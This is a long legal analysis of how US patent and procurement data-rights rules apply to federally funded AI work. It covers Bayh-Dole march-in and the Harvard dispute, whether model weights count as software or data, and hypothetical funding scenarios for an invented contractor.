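On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University that his department was starting the march-in process. He alleged that Harvard had disclosed inventions or elected title late, had not followed the preference for US manufacturing, and had not taken effective steps to put inventions to use. Lutnick threatened to license Harvard's patents to others and to take title where the university had missed deadlines. He gave Harvard until 5 September to list every patent from federal research grants and prove it had complied.

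The letter did not follow the usual procedure. According to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?*, the agency should first consult informally, and its formal notice must state the facts behind the action and the field of use for the proposed licence. Lutnick instead announced the march-in process and a review of Harvard's entire federally funded portfolio at the same time. The Commerce Department's authority was also in question. It oversees the Bayh-Dole regulations but can march in only on inventions it funded, and most federally funded patents at US universities come from medical research supported by other agencies.

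IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* reported that the administration had frozen Harvard's federal funding in April and that Harvard was suing to restore it. This dispute made the legal case for march-in look weaker. Lisa Ouellette, a Stanford law professor who studies patents, told Higher Ed Dive that the letter did not set out a legal theory. Even Justin Mendoza, whose organisation campaigns for march-in on drugs, objected that Lutnick had not identified a particular product that was overpriced or in short supply.

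If the government did act, Harvard could claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The law firm MBHB assesses this claim in *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*. The claim would be strongest if the government took title outright. A compulsory licence would leave Harvard with ownership and some income, so a court would weigh the economic damage, Harvard's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. MBHB thinks this test would favour Harvard, partly because the government had singled it out after 45 years without using the power. The government's best reply is that Harvard accepted these conditions when it took the grants, but that reply would be weaker if the government had not followed the procedure that came with them.

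Harvard disputed the allegations. In February 2026 GAO reported that no agency had yet exercised march-in rights, and in May Cummings wrote that the dispute had faded from the front pages without a resolution. The public record contains a threat and a demand for documents but no compulsory licence, so Cummings goes too far in treating the letter as the first invocation of march-in authority and a lasting change in enforcement.

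Lutnick has also sought a share of the profits, which the Act does not provide for. Zhang (2025) reported in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* that Lutnick said taxpayers should get half of what universities earn from federally funded patents. NIST then issued a funding call under which it may require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue. Congress considered profit-sharing when it drafted the Act but dropped it after agencies warned that it would discourage licensing, according to the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which lobbies to preserve the law.

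### Should agencies march in more often?

The argument for doing so is that if taxpayers fund the research behind a drug and many patients then cannot afford it, the public has not received much of the benefit. A second manufacturer would compete on price. The power may help even when it is not used. Several people told GAO that the possibility of march-in gives agencies leverage over owners who are slow to commercialise. This leverage is hard to measure, and it probably shrinks each time an agency refuses to march in, because owners learn that they can ignore the threat.

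Opponents mainly worry that march-in would discourage investment. A university invention often needs years of private spending before anyone can sell it, and an investor may not provide the money if an agency could later license it to a competitor. University officials also told GAO that their licences already set development deadlines, and that they can take an invention back from a company that misses them. Brian O'Shaughnessy, who chairs the Bayh-Dole Coalition's board, told Higher Ed Dive that marching in on Harvard would increase the risk of licensing any university technology developed with federal support.

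Judging by the available data, march-in would probably do little about drug prices overall. In one study that GAO reviewed, Ouellette and Bhaven Sampat looked at 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022. Only 68 had any patent that acknowledged federal funding, and only 18, or 2% of the total, had that acknowledgement in every patent. For the other drugs, a competitor with a march-in licence would still face patents that the agency could not license.

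On these figures, the likely harm to the drug industry as a whole is also limited, since most companies hold no patents that an agency could march in on. The risk falls mainly on startups built on university research, whose main asset may be one federally funded patent. The Bayh-Dole Coalition credits the law with nearly $2 trillion in economic output, but that total does not show how much of it would have happened under different rules. Some scholars think the Act itself holds back innovation, because exclusive licences keep other scientists from using basic discoveries.

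The case for marching in is strongest when an owner is leaving an important invention unused or cannot supply enough of it in an emergency. These situations are close to those the statute describes, and they do not require an agency to determine a fair price. Using march-in rights to control prices generally or to punish an institution would create more uncertainty for investors and have a weaker legal basis.

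### When the government can keep title

The Act lets an agency make exceptions to contractor ownership when it signs a funding agreement. One exception covers contractors that have no place of business in the United States or that a foreign government controls. Another covers intelligence work, if an authorised agency decides it must restrict the contractor's title to protect the security of its activities.

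The broadest exception is for "exceptional circumstances". Under the U.S. Code, an agency can restrict or remove the contractor's right to title if it determines that this will better promote the Act's objectives, which include commercialisation, competition and US manufacturing. The Department of Energy describes such a determination as a way to modify the usual division of rights, so it need not give the government full ownership. In 2021 the department used one to impose stricter domestic manufacturing requirements across its science and energy programmes. An agency that wanted to own the inventions from a major AI project could try the same route, but it would have to explain why this would promote the Act's objectives better than the normal rule.

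Another exception covers government-owned, contractor-operated facilities that the Department of Energy devotes primarily to nuclear weapons or naval reactors. The contractor may have no right to inventions made in those programmes, even if it employs all the scientists.

Older energy laws give the government stronger rights to large companies' inventions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the government title to inventions useful in atomic energy that arise from the Department of Energy's contracts, and bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. A 1974 statute applies a similar rule to the department's non-nuclear research. Bayh-Dole overrides these rules for small businesses and nonprofits, but a large company must ask the department for a waiver, which can cover a single invention or a class of inventions. The Secretary of Energy may consider a contractor's waiver request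 even for the weapons and naval reactor programmes, under the provision in CustomsMobile's *Protection of sensitive technical information*.

The Department of Energy granted a class waiver of this kind to BWXT, a nuclear contractor. It cited Executive Order 12591 but excluded inventions related to weapons, naval propulsion and uranium enrichment. The choice of agency could matter a great deal to a large AI company. It would expect to keep title to its inventions under an ordinary Defense Department contract, but would need a waiver to keep title under a Department of Energy contract.

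Other transaction agreements may fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act, as GAO notes, so the government may have to negotiate for a patent licence and march-in rights as well as data rights.

### What this means for AI

March-in would give a competitor much less of an AI system than of a drug. A company that gets a licence to a drug patent can read how to make the drug in the patent and start manufacturing. Suppose instead that an AI company had patented a training method it developed with federal money, and an agency forced it to license a rival. The rival could use the method, but it would get no training data, code, model weights or staff. Those are not patents, and a march-in licence does not oblige anyone to hand them over. (A separate statute lets the government itself use patents without permission, subject to compensation, but that does not provide the missing files either.)

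Companies also choose what to patent. A patent makes the method public, and a company in a fast-moving field may prefer to keep it secret. GAO cites one researcher's estimate that only half of the firms doing research and development patent their innovations, and notes that some deliberately don't patent their most important ones.

Federal funding makes secrecy harder, though. A company must disclose any subject invention that "is or may be patentable", whether or not it wants a patent. If an AI lab discovered a more efficient training process under a federal contract, it would have to tell the agency. If it then declined title to keep the process secret, the agency could take title and apply for the patent itself. For an AI company, this may be a more serious consequence of the Act than march-in. The duty to disclose would not cover unpatentable discoveries, such as a purely mathematical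 result.

Inventions by AI systems create a further gap. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law. The USPTO's November 2025 guidance, which replaced its 2024 guidance, treats AI systems as tools, however sophisticated. A person who uses one can be the inventor only if they conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Recognising that a system's output is useful is probably not enough.

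Suppose a company's AI agents devise a new chip layout during a government contract, and no employee contributes to the idea. Nobody could validly patent the layout, so it would probably not be a subject invention. The Act would then give the government no licence, no right to disclosure and no power to march in. Congress wrote these rules assuming that a person would make the invention and report it to an employer.

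As AI does more of the research, the Act could therefore cover less of what public money produces. A company that wanted a patent would have reason to emphasise its employees' part in an invention, while one that preferred secrecy could credit the AI and argue that it had nothing to disclose. An agency could guard against this by requiring the company to report important technical results, patentable or not, and by specifying in the contract the agency's licence to use them.

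## Do the rules cover weights, training code and know-how?

Patents cover only part of a working AI system, so a government's rights in the rest depend mostly on the data rules. Those rules were written with engineering drawings and ordinary programs in mind. Training code fits them easily, and model weights could fit in more than one way. Some training data may fall outside the defence rules, and the engineers' unwritten knowledge does fall outside them.

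### Code, manuals and test results

Training code is computer software, and the Department of Defense's definition of software is broad enough to include the configuration files that record how the company set up a training run. The government's licence depends on who funded the code, as with any other program.

The rule for commercial software may not apply to training code, because it requires the company to have offered the software to the public. AI companies sell access to their models but usually keep the training code to themselves. So if a contract required delivery of privately funded training code, the government would probably get restricted rights, which limit use to one computer at a time. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, so an agency that wanted to use the code would have to negotiate a wider licence.

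The government gets unlimited rights in the manuals and test results that the contract requires, no matter who paid for the model. An agency could therefore publish a report on how often a model gives dangerous answers, even if it could not show anyone the model.

### Three readings of the weights

Suppose a company delivers a file of several hundred billion numbers and a short program that loads them and runs the model. The program is software. The file could be software, a computer database or technical data, and the government's licence depends on how the file is classified.

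The best argument that weights are software is that the definition ends by including "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced, recreated, or recompiled". Nobody could recreate the working model from the short program alone. Evans and Conroy (2024), in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, also treat an update to a model's parameters as a modification of code. The main objection is that weights do not instruct a computer to do anything. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes them as numerical settings that need separate software to run.

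A weights file also fits the definition of a computer database, which is a collection of data in a form that a computer can process. But so does almost any digital file, including a compiled program. The drafters dealt with this overlap by excluding software and databases from each other's definitions. These exclusions do not settle how to classify weights, because someone has to decide whether weights are software or a database before either exclusion applies.

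Calling the file a database does not settle which licence applies either. According to Evans and Conroy, a database can count as technical data, but one whose contents are not scientific or technical may fall outside the defence clauses.

One could also call the weights technical data, on the view that they record what the network learned, but only if they don't count as software, which the definition of technical data excludes. Even then, it would be odd to treat the weights as information about a product, since they are most of the product.

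The standard defence licence under each reading would be:

| Reading of the weights | Company paid for development | Government paid for development | Model is a commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Restricted rights | Unlimited rights | The company's own licence |
| Technical data, including a database of technical information | Limited rights, but unlimited if necessary for operation | Unlimited rights | Mostly internal government use, with a similar exception for operating data |
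| Database of other information | No standard licence | No standard licence | Whatever the contract grants |

The exception for operating data is the greatest danger to the company. A model cannot operate without its weights, so an agency could argue that the exception lets it give them to a competitor, even if the company paid for all of their development. Evans and Conroy report that the department has historically interpreted this category extremely broadly, and in *FlightSafety* the court refused to accept private funding as a reason to restrict such data.

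The company could reply that the category covers information that helps people operate a product, such as instructions, but not a working part of the product. This is the better argument, because otherwise the government could get unlimited rights in the core of a privately developed model by classifying it as data.

Evans and Conroy thought the department could not stretch the operating category to cover software under the older clauses, so on their reading a company could avoid this dispute by establishing that the weights were software. The February 2026 text makes this less certain. In the department's instructions to contracting officers, the list of material that carries unlimited rights now begins by naming technical data, software and documentation together, so read literally it includes any software necessary for operation. This is probably another accident of merging two sets of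 rules, since a separate paragraph still gives the government only restricted rights in privately funded software.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers may also struggle to show that they are commercial software. Evans and Conroy say the civilian rules cover software offered to the public as a service, but they do not say the same of the defence rules. If the Defense Department asked for a copy of weights that no customer had received, it could argue that the company had no customary licence for them. The company would answer that its subscribers already license the model as a whole.

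No regulation settles how to classify weights. The 2026 rewrite reissued the definitions without mentioning weights, although the department had published guidance on AI programmes five months earlier. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), weights fit the existing categories poorly and sometimes not at all. Neither that article nor Evans and Conroy cites a ruling on weights by a court or a board of contract appeals, so the question is probably still open.

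Model weights seem best classified as software, because the weights and the program that runs them work together and neither is much use alone. The government and the contractor can avoid leaving the question to a judge if their contract lists the weights as a separate deliverable and names the licence that applies to them, regardless of how they are classified. The classification matters less in civilian contracts, where the standard clause counts software as data.

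### Why weights depend on secrecy

The government's licence restricts only the government and anyone it shares the weights with. To stop others from using the weights, the company needs a patent, a copyright or a trade secret, and its legal position is weaker for weights than for code.

Copyright protects training code that programmers wrote, but a court might find that nobody holds a copyright in the weights. US copyright law requires a human author, and the weights are numbers that an optimisation program adjusted repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. The company could point to its engineers' choices of data, network design and settings, but those choices affect the individual numbers only indirectly, and copyright does not cover methods.

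Patents can protect some of the technology around the weights. Whiteford's *AI in the Deal Room* mentions improvements in model training, data-processing techniques and inference pipelines (the systems that run a trained model). A patent on a training method would not by itself stop someone who obtained the finished weights from running them. Software patents also face an obstacle in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make the idea patentable.

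That leaves trade secrecy as the way to protect weights. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce*, an opinion piece from July 2026, reaches the same conclusion about contractors' prompts, workflows and logs, citing *Alice* and the lack of a human author. It does not discuss weights, but the same reasoning applies to them. Ocean Tomo's *Redefining Asset Recognition and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also suggests trade secrecy for weights that competitors cannot reverse-engineer. Because trade secrets are not registered, a company's most valuable asset may be missing from a list of its registered rights. This is one reason such a list seldom answers the main IP questions in an AI deal, as Katten's *AI deals call for tailored approach to address hidden risks* warns buyers.

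Disclosure is therefore much more damaging for weights than for code. If the training code leaked, the company could still bring copyright claims against people who copied it. If the weights leaked and no copyright covered them, the company could pursue whoever stole them or broke a contract, but it might have no claim against people who later downloaded a public copy. According to Cooley, companies that publish their weights often attach terms on commercial use and redistribution. Without copyright, those terms would be enforceable only as a contract with the people who accepted them.

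A clerical mistake could have the same effect as a leak. Suppose an engineer uploads the weights to an agency's server without the required marking, and the agency passes them to other contractors without restrictions. The company probably could not add the marking afterwards, because the file would already have left the government. A rival that received the weights would need only enough computers to run them, whereas one that received unmarked drawings of the radar receiver would still have to set up a production line.

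Correct markings help only if the people who receive the file protect it. The Department of Defense's standard nondisclosure agreement requires outside recipients to take physical security measures and to destroy their copies within 30 days of an agreed date. A company handing over weights would want more specific terms, such as encryption and a list of approved machines. It would also want to limit unplanned deliveries. Evans and Conroy warn that the government could use broad audit rights to obtain a database, for instance while checking for vulnerabilities. An auditor could obtain weights the same way.

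### Training data

A training dataset is more clearly a database than a weights file is, so it generally doesn't count as software. In a defence contract, the government's standard rights to it depend on whether its contents are scientific or technical. In *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data*, the Air Force lawyers Bowne and Holte describe a case in which the government claimed rights in a contractor's vendor lists. The Court of Federal Claims ruled against the government, holding that technical data does not include everything a contractor provides under a contract. Bowne and Holte conclude that the defence rules provide no rights to datasets.

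A dataset of engine temperatures or radar echoes is still technical data, and the government gets unlimited rights in it if the contract specified the tests that produced it. Evans and Conroy argue only that some datasets may be neither software nor technical data, such as a database of claims made under a benefits programme and how they were resolved.

On this view, scientific measurements in a general-purpose model's training data would be technical data, and computer programs in it might still count as software. Novels, news articles and people's ratings of chatbot answers would probably be neither.

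This gap matters because an agency with a good dataset can train a model with similar abilities without seeing the original model's code. Evans and Conroy advise defence contractors to consider asserting that their datasets are not technical. They also suggest keeping dataset updates outside the contract and offering fixed models that do not learn from the agency's use. Civilian agencies are in a stronger position because, according to Evans and Conroy, they can obtain the right to use a database for any purpose inside the government, even if the contractor only used it to perform the contract.

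Copyright can also make it hard for an agency to obtain training data. A company may have licensed some of the data from publishers and collected much of the rest from the web. A defence contractor may not put other people's copyrighted material into a deliverable unless it has obtained a suitable licence for the government. Contracting officers can approve an exception only if the government cannot otherwise meet its needs, or if the savings outweigh the lack of a licence. Nobody could realistically license every page in a large web dataset, so an agency might have to settle for a description of the data and the tools the company used to collect and filter it.

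Bowne and Holte propose writing data rights into the contract. Their sample clauses define data as any recorded information and require the contractor to deliver it with labels in a machine-readable format and to keep it for a period such as three years after the work ends. The format matters because, by their account, preparing badly organised data can take nearly 80% of an AI project's development time. Agencies can use these clauses immediately in "other transaction" agreements but need higher-level approval to put them in an ordinary procurement contract.

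Bowne and Holte also argue that if a contractor trains a model on government-owned data, the government should negotiate at least government purpose rights in the model. The standard clauses may not give an agency those rights, even if it supplied the data.

### Know-how

Technical data means *recorded* information, so the standard clauses give the government no licence in what engineers know but have not written down, such as how to tell from experience that a training run is about to fail. The funding test does not oblige anyone to record that knowledge.

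The clauses cover written know-how, but the government's rights in it may be narrow. A document describing the training process step by step would probably count as software, since the definition includes algorithms and processes. If it counted as technical data instead, it would resemble detailed manufacturing data. The government gets unlimited rights in operating information, but the rules exclude detailed manufacturing data from that category. Either way, if the company had paid to develop the process, the government would normally get only a restricted or limited licence.

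Logs can reveal know-how that a company meant to keep. According to IPWatchdog, AI agents record their intermediate steps and changes to their prompts in enough detail for the logs to serve as an operations manual. An agency that owned the logs, as a draft clause from the General Services Administration would allow, could give them to a cheaper contractor. The article probably overstates how useful the logs would be. It warns that a model asked to summarise its own processing may invent an explanation. Even an accurate record of what a system did may not show why its engineers designed it that way.

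An agency that wants know-how has to ask for it in the contract, and documentation is the easiest thing to ask for. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* advises programmes to schedule deliveries so that the government or another contractor can take over, and to identify the handover point in the product's development plan. For an agency that is unsure what it will need, the Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions* suggests a priced option, which lets the agency buy data or rights later at a price agreed in advance.

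Such requirements may become more common. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* predicts that the Defense Department will demand more data under a revised manual. The manual applies to other transaction agreements as well as ordinary contracts.

Manuals rarely capture how experts solve unexpected problems, so an AI contract could require the company to record failed experiments as well as successful ones. It could also make part of the payment depend on whether a government team can train a small version of the model from the documents alone. The attempt would reveal omissions that someone reading the documents would miss.

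An agency would also need experienced people to improve a frontier model independently. The contract could require the company to train government staff or arrange secondments, in which government engineers work on the company's team for several months. It could also name key employees whom the company may not replace without approval. If the government expected to take over the whole project, it could get the company to promise not to obstruct employees who wanted to transfer.

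But the company cannot promise that its employees will accept a transfer. They can refuse or resign, and a rival AI company can often pay far more than a public agency. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Engineers who move to the government can use their general skills, but they generally still owe their former employer a duty of confidentiality and cannot use its trade secrets. The contract should therefore also release them from that duty for work on the project.

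Some employees may object to the work itself. Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel Project Maven, a military programme to identify objects in drone footage. Google did not cancel the contract, but it later declined to seek follow-on work. An agency whose contractor declines further work could hold every licence it had negotiated and still lose access to the people who built the system.

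### Who may retrain the model

In August 2025 the Defense Department issued a supplement to its IP guidebook about AI programmes. As Trope quotes it, the supplement uses the term "model data" for the weights, biases and other parameters of trained models, among other things, and explains that these determine whether someone can maintain a model, retrain it or modify its behaviour. It advises programmes that will retrain models or transfer them between platforms to address in their IP strategy how to secure rights in the training data, weights and supporting documentation. This is sound advice, because a team with only the weights may be able to fine-tune a model but cannot repeat the original training to correct a mistake.

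"Model data" is a planning term, not a legal category. The definitions that took effect in February 2026 do not include it, so labelling a weights file "model data" gives the government no licence.

Trope counts nine references to retraining in the supplement's fifteen pages and criticises the supplement for not specifying whether the company, the department, both together or a competing contractor would do it. AI developers often keep a model as a "black box", which customers can use but not inspect, and they may charge a great deal for permission to retrain it or refuse altogether. Retraining could also change what the model is used for. In Trope's example, a company builds a system for aerial reconnaissance and the department later adapts it to select targets for an armed drone, which the company understood its contract to prohibit.

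The criticism is fair, since a company cannot price a licence or decide whether to bid without knowing who will use it. But Trope reads too much into the reference to modifying a model's behaviour, taking it to mean that retraining is not mainly about correcting or upgrading the model. The same passage mentions maintenance, and fixing almost any fault in a model changes how it behaves. The supplement also lists modification by the government or outside partners as a possible objective. It evidently allows for someone other than the developer to retrain a model, and leaves each programme to decide who.

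If the contract does not address retraining, the government's own staff could still retrain delivered weights under the standard restricted-rights or limited-rights licence, since both let the government modify what it holds. It could bring in outside contractors without the company's permission only under the narrow exceptions to those licences. A commercial licence could prohibit retraining entirely. If the company provides the model as a service, the department can have it retrained only if the contract requires the company to do it or to give the department access.

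## Who counts as having paid for a model?

Retraining also makes it harder to work out who paid for a model. The funding test depends on accountants being able to match money to parts of a program, but a training run can change every part at once. The cases below apply the test to an invented company, Larkfield, which must deliver finished weights to the Defense Department, and use illustrative figures. No regulation settles whether weights count as software, but they are treated as software here. Until the discussion of public sales, the model is also assumed not to be commercial software.

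### An adaptation in a separate file

Larkfield has spent $2 billion of its own money on a base model, which it finished and tested before signing any government contract. The Defense Department then pays it $50 million to adapt the model to analyse radar signals. Larkfield's engineers do not change the base weights. They save the adaptation as a small add-on file, which the program loads together with the base.

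This case is fairly easy because the Defense Department's *Class Deviation* applies the funding test to the smallest separable part of the software. The base and the add-on are separate files with separate budgets, so the government gets restricted rights in the base and unlimited rights in the add-on.

Rights in each part of a project depend on who paid to develop that part, not on each side's share of the total. Bodner's *The Agile Contractor Guide To DoD Data Rights* gives the example of the P-8 reconnaissance aircraft. The department may have paid billions to develop the aircraft, but if the contractor spent $50,000 of its own money on the pilot's rotating seat, the department does not get unlimited rights in the seat's design. DeVecchio's *Taking the Mystery Out of Data Rights* calls it a common error to treat a whole project as mixed-funded because both sides paid for some of it.

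The dates matter because if Larkfield had signed the contract while the base model was still in training, and had used government money to finish it, the base model itself would have had mixed funding.

The government's rights in the add-on are worth less than they seem, because the add-on adjusts one particular set of base weights. A rival could not use it with a different model, and it would stop being useful if Larkfield replaced the base. The training examples and code that Larkfield produced for the adaptation would be more valuable, because a rival could use them to adapt its own model. The department should list them as deliverables too.

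### An adaptation that changes every weight

Suppose Larkfield instead spends the $50 million training the base model itself further. This produces a single file, the same size as the original, with every number slightly changed. The government has paid about 2.4% of the combined cost of $2.05 billion.

The government would argue that the new file can't be divided, so the whole file has mixed funding. The regulation's example of a separable part is a subroutine that performs a specific function, and no single weight does that. Evans and Conroy point out that the contractor generally has to prove private funding, and may be unable to identify separable parts of a black-box model. Because funding can count as mixed however small the government's share is, the government would get government purpose rights in the entire file. Once the five-year period ended, the government could let Larkfield's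 competitors sell a model that contains most of what Larkfield bought with its $2 billion.

Larkfield could reply that simple arithmetic separates the two contributions:

new weights = base weights + changes

Larkfield paid for the base weights and the government paid for the changes, so each could have its own licence. The government would object that the changes do nothing by themselves, but neither does the add-on file in the previous case, and it would be odd for the government's rights to depend on how the engineers saved their work. However, the department receives and runs a single file, and a judge may not think it practicable to apply two licences to every number in it.

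Larkfield could also argue that it had finished developing the model before the government paid anything. DeVecchio cites *Bell Helicopter Textron*, in which the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals recognised that work on an item often continues after it counts as developed, so later improvements may not give the government wider rights. But DeVecchio accepts that the government might get wider rights if work under the contract substantially changes the smallest elements of the software. Further training changes all the weights, perhaps by tiny amounts, and the rules do not specify whether to judge a substantial change by how many weights changed or by how differently the model behaves.

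This second argument could backfire. If Larkfield's $2 billion belongs to an earlier, finished product, the government could call the new file a separate product that it alone paid to develop, and claim unlimited rights immediately. The National Law Review warns that the government may make such a claim about fine-tuned weights even when the base model is entirely commercial. The claim is weak because the definition of exclusive government funding excludes anything developed partly at private expense, and the new model could not exist without the private work.

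The most likely result is probably that the government would get government purpose rights in the new file and restricted rights in the original base. That would not help Larkfield much, since the new file can do nearly everything the base can. But the National Law Review finds no clear answer in the regulations, so neither side should rely on winning.

Settling the licence in the contract would be safer. For technical data with mixed funding, the U.S. Code's *Proprietary Contractor Data and Rights in Technical Data* requires the department to negotiate rights as early as practicable, preferably before the parties sign. The negotiators must consider the government's interest in competition and in encouraging companies to invest their own money. The same approach would suit model weights. Larkfield could ask for a period longer than five years, or accept a lower price in return for restricted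 rights in the whole file. It could also use an add-on file if that performed well enough.

The risk is greater with a civilian agency. Evans and Conroy think even a small update to a model's parameters could arguably give the agency unlimited rights in the delivered model, because the civilian rules do not expressly require agencies to look at the smallest separable part. DeVecchio applies the part-by-part analysis to civilian contracts too, but the civilian clause covers whatever the contractor first produces under the contract. That description fits a retrained file quite well, so Larkfield should plan for Evans and Conroy's less favourable reading.

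### A training run that goes over budget

Larkfield next agrees to train a new model from scratch for a fixed price of $1 billion. Hardware failures and an abandoned first attempt raise the cost to $1.6 billion, and Larkfield pays the extra $600 million itself.

Larkfield has covered 37.5% of the cost, but overruns on a fixed-price contract do not count as private funding, so the government gets unlimited rights in the weights, just as it would if the run had cost $1 billion.

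The rule makes sense because Larkfield promised a working model for $1 billion and accepted the risk that it would cost more. Without the rule, a company could bid too low to win the contract and then use its losses to claim stronger rights. But the rule is harsh on a company doing work whose cost is hard to predict. If the parties had agreed at the start that Larkfield would pay for $600 million of the development outside the contract, the model would have had mixed funding and the government would have received only government purpose rights. A company that expects to lose money on a training run should therefore negotiate its contribution before it signs.

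The contract should also define when the model is finished, for example by requiring a certain score on a set of tests. The overrun rule covers only the costs needed to complete development. If Larkfield spends its own money on a better version after the model passes the tests, that spending is not an overrun.

### Research charged to overhead

Larkfield also spends $500 million on general research into more efficient training and charges it to an indirect cost pool. If 40% of the pool is allocated to government contracts, the government reimburses $200 million of the research through the prices it pays. Under the funding test, the entire $500 million still counts as private funding.

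The U.S. Code requires this treatment for technical data, and the department's definitions extend it to software. It also affects patents. According to Hogan Lovells (2006), inventions from properly classified independent research are not subject inventions, so the government gets no patent licence even though it subsidised the work.

Companies therefore have a strong incentive to charge research to overhead. In *ATK Thiokol v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit considered when they may do so. ATK was upgrading its Castor rocket motor and had a commercial contract to supply Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It wanted to treat the upgrade as independent research, whose cost it could spread across its other contracts, including those with the US government. The government's contracting officer said the work was part of the Mitsubishi contract.

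The trial court had found that ATK and Mitsubishi did not intend their contract to pay for the upgrade, that the wider market for the motor looked viable, and that ATK had followed its disclosed accounting practices. The Federal Circuit also sided with ATK. According to Crowell & Moring's *IR&D Definition Clarified*, the decision means that research remains independent unless a contract specifically requires it, even if the company needs the research to perform the contract.

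The wording of Larkfield's contract could therefore determine who counts as having paid for a new training method. If the contract only requires a model that reaches a certain score, Larkfield may be able to charge the work of developing the method to overhead. If the contract lists the method as a research task, Larkfield has to charge the work to the contract, and the government gets unlimited rights in the resulting code. Larkfield could not reclassify its whole $600 million overrun as overhead, because most of it went on the training run the contract specifically required.

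Congress wanted companies to pursue their own ideas, so the government can contribute $200 million and receive only restricted rights, which may seem unfair. Another provision of the U.S. Code protects a contractor's freedom to choose which technologies it researches, as long as its chief executive determines that the spending will advance the department's needs. An agency that wants broad rights in a particular method should put that research in the contract and pay for it directly.

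### Computing power and data instead of money

Now suppose the Defense Department pays Larkfield nothing but gives it time on a government supercomputer worth $700 million. Larkfield spends $300 million of its own money on staff and data. The rules classify development by how someone charged its costs, and nobody has charged the computing time to Larkfield's contract. The project does not fit any of the three categories:

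- Exclusively private funding requires development to rely "entirely" on private costs, but the government supplied most of the resources.
- Mixed funding requires someone to charge part of the cost directly to a government contract, which nobody did.
- Exclusive government funding rules out any private contribution, and Larkfield spent $300 million.

Larkfield would argue that it paid every development cost recorded in its accounts, so the government should get only restricted rights. The government would answer that a project that used $700 million of public computing is not private in any ordinary sense. Both arguments are reasonable, and it is unclear from the definitions which is correct.

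The government would have a stronger case if it had bought the computing from a cloud company. That company would have charged its costs to a government contract, and the definition of mixed funding does not specify whose contract it must be. To avoid the dispute, the parties could agree on a value for the computing and name the licence the government gets in return.

If the government supplies technical data and Larkfield corrects or labels it, the department's instructions give the government unlimited rights in the corrected version. A model trained on the data is not a corrected dataset, so the funding test still applies to the model. But if the government supplies the weights of an existing model, a retrained version looks like a change to government-furnished software. The instructions would then give the government unlimited rights in the retrained version, even if Larkfield paid for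 the retraining. Larkfield could object because the contract clause is worded more narrowly than the instructions.

An agency that supplies data may also gain control over what the company does with the model. According to the National Law Review, White House budget office memoranda from April 2025 bar vendors to covered agencies from using nonpublic government data to train models for purposes outside the contract. Larkfield could own a model trained on such data and still be unable to sell it to anyone else.

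### Models trained on another model's outputs

A company can train a small model to imitate a larger one by using the larger model's answers as training examples, a process called distillation. Suppose Larkfield distills the model it built under the $1 billion contract, and spends $20 million of its own money to generate the answers and train the small model.

The small model has new weights, and Larkfield paid for all the work that produced them, so a literal reading of the funding test gives the government only restricted rights. The government could argue that much of the small model's ability came from public spending on the larger one. But the test depends on who paid to develop the software itself, and paying for a tool does not normally make someone a funder of everything its owner later makes with it. Larkfield has the better argument, unless it charged some of the cost of generating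 the answers to the government contract.

A company could use this gap to move much of the value of a publicly funded model into a private one. Evans and Conroy say that contractors can generally use data they generate under a contract, but that agencies increasingly restrict such use. An agency that wants rights in distilled models should define those models in the contract and specify its licence to them.

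The government might also want to distil Larkfield's private base model. The restricted-rights rules forbid outside contractors from reverse engineering, but they do not specify whether training an imitation counts. Larkfield should ask for an express ban on distillation.

### Successor models

Two years later, Larkfield uses its own money to train its next model, and its engineers apply what they learned on the government contract. The engineers' added experience does not give the government data rights in the new weights. But if one of the methods they learned was a patented subject invention, the government's patent licence still covers that method in the new model.

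Reused code also keeps its old licence. If Larkfield delivers government-funded training code again under another contract, the government has the same rights as before, and Larkfield may not charge for them a second time. Evans and Conroy warn that a company could be accused of false claims if it cannot trace which parts of a model the government already has rights in.

The result is less clear if Larkfield starts from the government-funded weights and spends $50 million of its own on further training. This is the earlier dispute over a fully retrained model, with the parties reversed. If the model in that dispute counts as a single mixed-funded item, so does this one, and the government gets only government purpose rights in the new version, even though it paid for most of it. The government keeps its unlimited rights in the older weights but may not have a copy of them, so the contract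 should require Larkfield to hand over the last version trained entirely with government money.

### Selling the model to the public

Larkfield could avoid most of these disputes if its model qualified as commercial software, because its own licence would then replace the funding test. It could argue that the radar adaptation was a minor modification, even if it changed every weight, because AI companies routinely offer fine-tuning to business customers. If that argument succeeded, the government would get only the usual licence.

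Larkfield might even claim that the model the government paid $1 billion to train is commercial software. The definition of commercial software doesn't depend on who paid for development, so a general-purpose model could qualify if Larkfield planned to put it on sale by the delivery date. The argument would be much weaker if the model were designed only for military use, or if Larkfield sold access to it but never licensed the weights. The department should settle this before it commits the money.

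In a contract with a civilian agency, commercial status alone may not be enough. Evans and Conroy advise that the contract must also include the commercial licence and omit or limit the standard data-rights clauses.

A special clause can also make the funding test irrelevant. LexBlog describes a federal AI clause that defines "custom developments" to include changes made to a model by training or fine-tuning. Another LexBlog article warns that the clause gives the government full ownership of these developments, and that a company might need the contracting officer's permission to use them commercially. Under such a clause, Larkfield could lose title to an adaptation even if it had paid for the work.

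### The records each side needs

A company cannot easily reconstruct the funding of a training run years later. Bodner advises contractors to document what the software is, who funded it, how they tested it and whether it has commercial uses. For a model, Larkfield would need:

- a dated copy of the base weights from before the contract, with test results showing that the model already worked;
- a digital fingerprint of each important version, meaning a short code that changes if anyone alters the file;
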